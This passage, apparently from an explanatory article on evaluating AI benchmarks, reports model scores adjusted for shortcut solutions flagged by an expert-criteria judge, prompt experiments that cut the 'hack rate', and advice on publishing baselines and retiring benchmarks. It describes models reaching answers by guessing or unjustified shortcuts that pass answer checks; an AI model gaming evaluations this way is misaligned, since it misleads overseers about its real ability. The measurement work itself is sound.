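| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 37.5% | 8.1 |
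| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 40.4% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 33.1% | 8.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 30.1% | 7.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 26.0% | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 15.8% | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 11.0% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 5.7% | 4.4 |

GPT-5.5 drops from first place to third, behind Kimi-K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The new order at the top is uncertain, because there are about 320 solutions per model and the judge is wrong a quarter of the time. The overall drop is harder to dismiss, since the same panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems.

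Ren and colleagues also turned the experts' criteria into four sets of instructions for the models. The first bans specific shortcuts. The second requires proof that the answer is the only possible one. The third describes how the solution will be graded but allows an exhaustive search where that is the intended method. The fourth and strictest has the model name its method before starting and label each key step as derived or guessed. All four let the model decline to answer. The table gives accuracy for the three models tested.

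| Model | Ordinary prompt | Banned shortcuts | Proof required | Grading explained | Method named first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23.5% | 19.0% | 18.5% | 20.8% | 18.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.0% | 47.9% | 46.7% | 49.1% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.0% | 47.9% | 47.6% | 49.4% | 46.7% |

Across the three models, the strictest prompt reduced accuracy from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the adjusted score fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Ren and colleagues infer that most of the lost points had come from shortcuts. This fits Gemini, whose adjusted score barely moved. But Claude Opus 4.7's adjusted score fell from 41.2% to 33.0%, so about half of its 16-point loss in accuracy came from solutions of a kind the judge accepts. Explaining the grading seems the better choice, since it nearly halved the hack rate and slightly raised the average adjusted score. Some of that improvement may be cosmetic,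 because the prompts use the same criteria as the judge, and a model can learn from them what a sound solution should look like.

For document benchmarks, the equivalent of a derivation is the path from the evidence to the answer. A judge could check whether the cited passages together establish the answer, as long as experts have labeled enough cases to measure the judge's errors. Ren and colleagues advise against using their audit where recall is the intended skill, and questions whose answers are stated outright in the document don't need a derivation either.

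### What to publish with a benchmark

Readers can judge a score on a document benchmark only if its builders publish the results of the simpler methods too.

| Result | What to include |
|---|---|
| Position histogram | Counts by absolute and relative position within groups of similar document length, and the share of evidence nobody could locate |
| Position-only scores | Random choice, openings, endings, and the best fixed set or trained probe, chosen on separate documents |
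| Abstract-only score | The same system with the abstract, the body and the full text |
| No-document score | Several current models, with the score from guessing and from always choosing the most common option |
| Results by position | Questions, documents, score and interval for each group, with the natural and equally weighted averages |
| Retirement rule | When to remove a question, when to retire the whole test, and who decides |

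The last item is easy to postpone. In *Deprecating Benchmarks*, San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025) recommend planning a benchmark's retirement when creating it. They suggest partial retirement for problems the builder can correct, such as skewed or leaked answers, and full retirement when the task itself no longer matters. They deliberately set no numerical thresholds, so each builder has to choose some.

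One reasonable rule is to repeat *RECON*'s no-document filter at regular intervals with three current models, again removing questions that at least two of them answer correctly. On four-option questions, lucky guesses would cause a single run to remove about 16% of sound questions. Requiring each model to be right twice, with the options reshuffled and fresh guesses each time, would reduce this to about 1%. Once the best systems score as high as label errors allow on questions about every part of the documents, the test can no longer rank them and should be retired or replaced.

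After each removal, the builder has to recalculate the position histogram and the heuristic scores, and give the benchmark a new version number, as San Joaquin and colleagues advise. If the builder has also published every system's answer to every question, anyone can rescore the old systems on the remaining questions without rerunning them.
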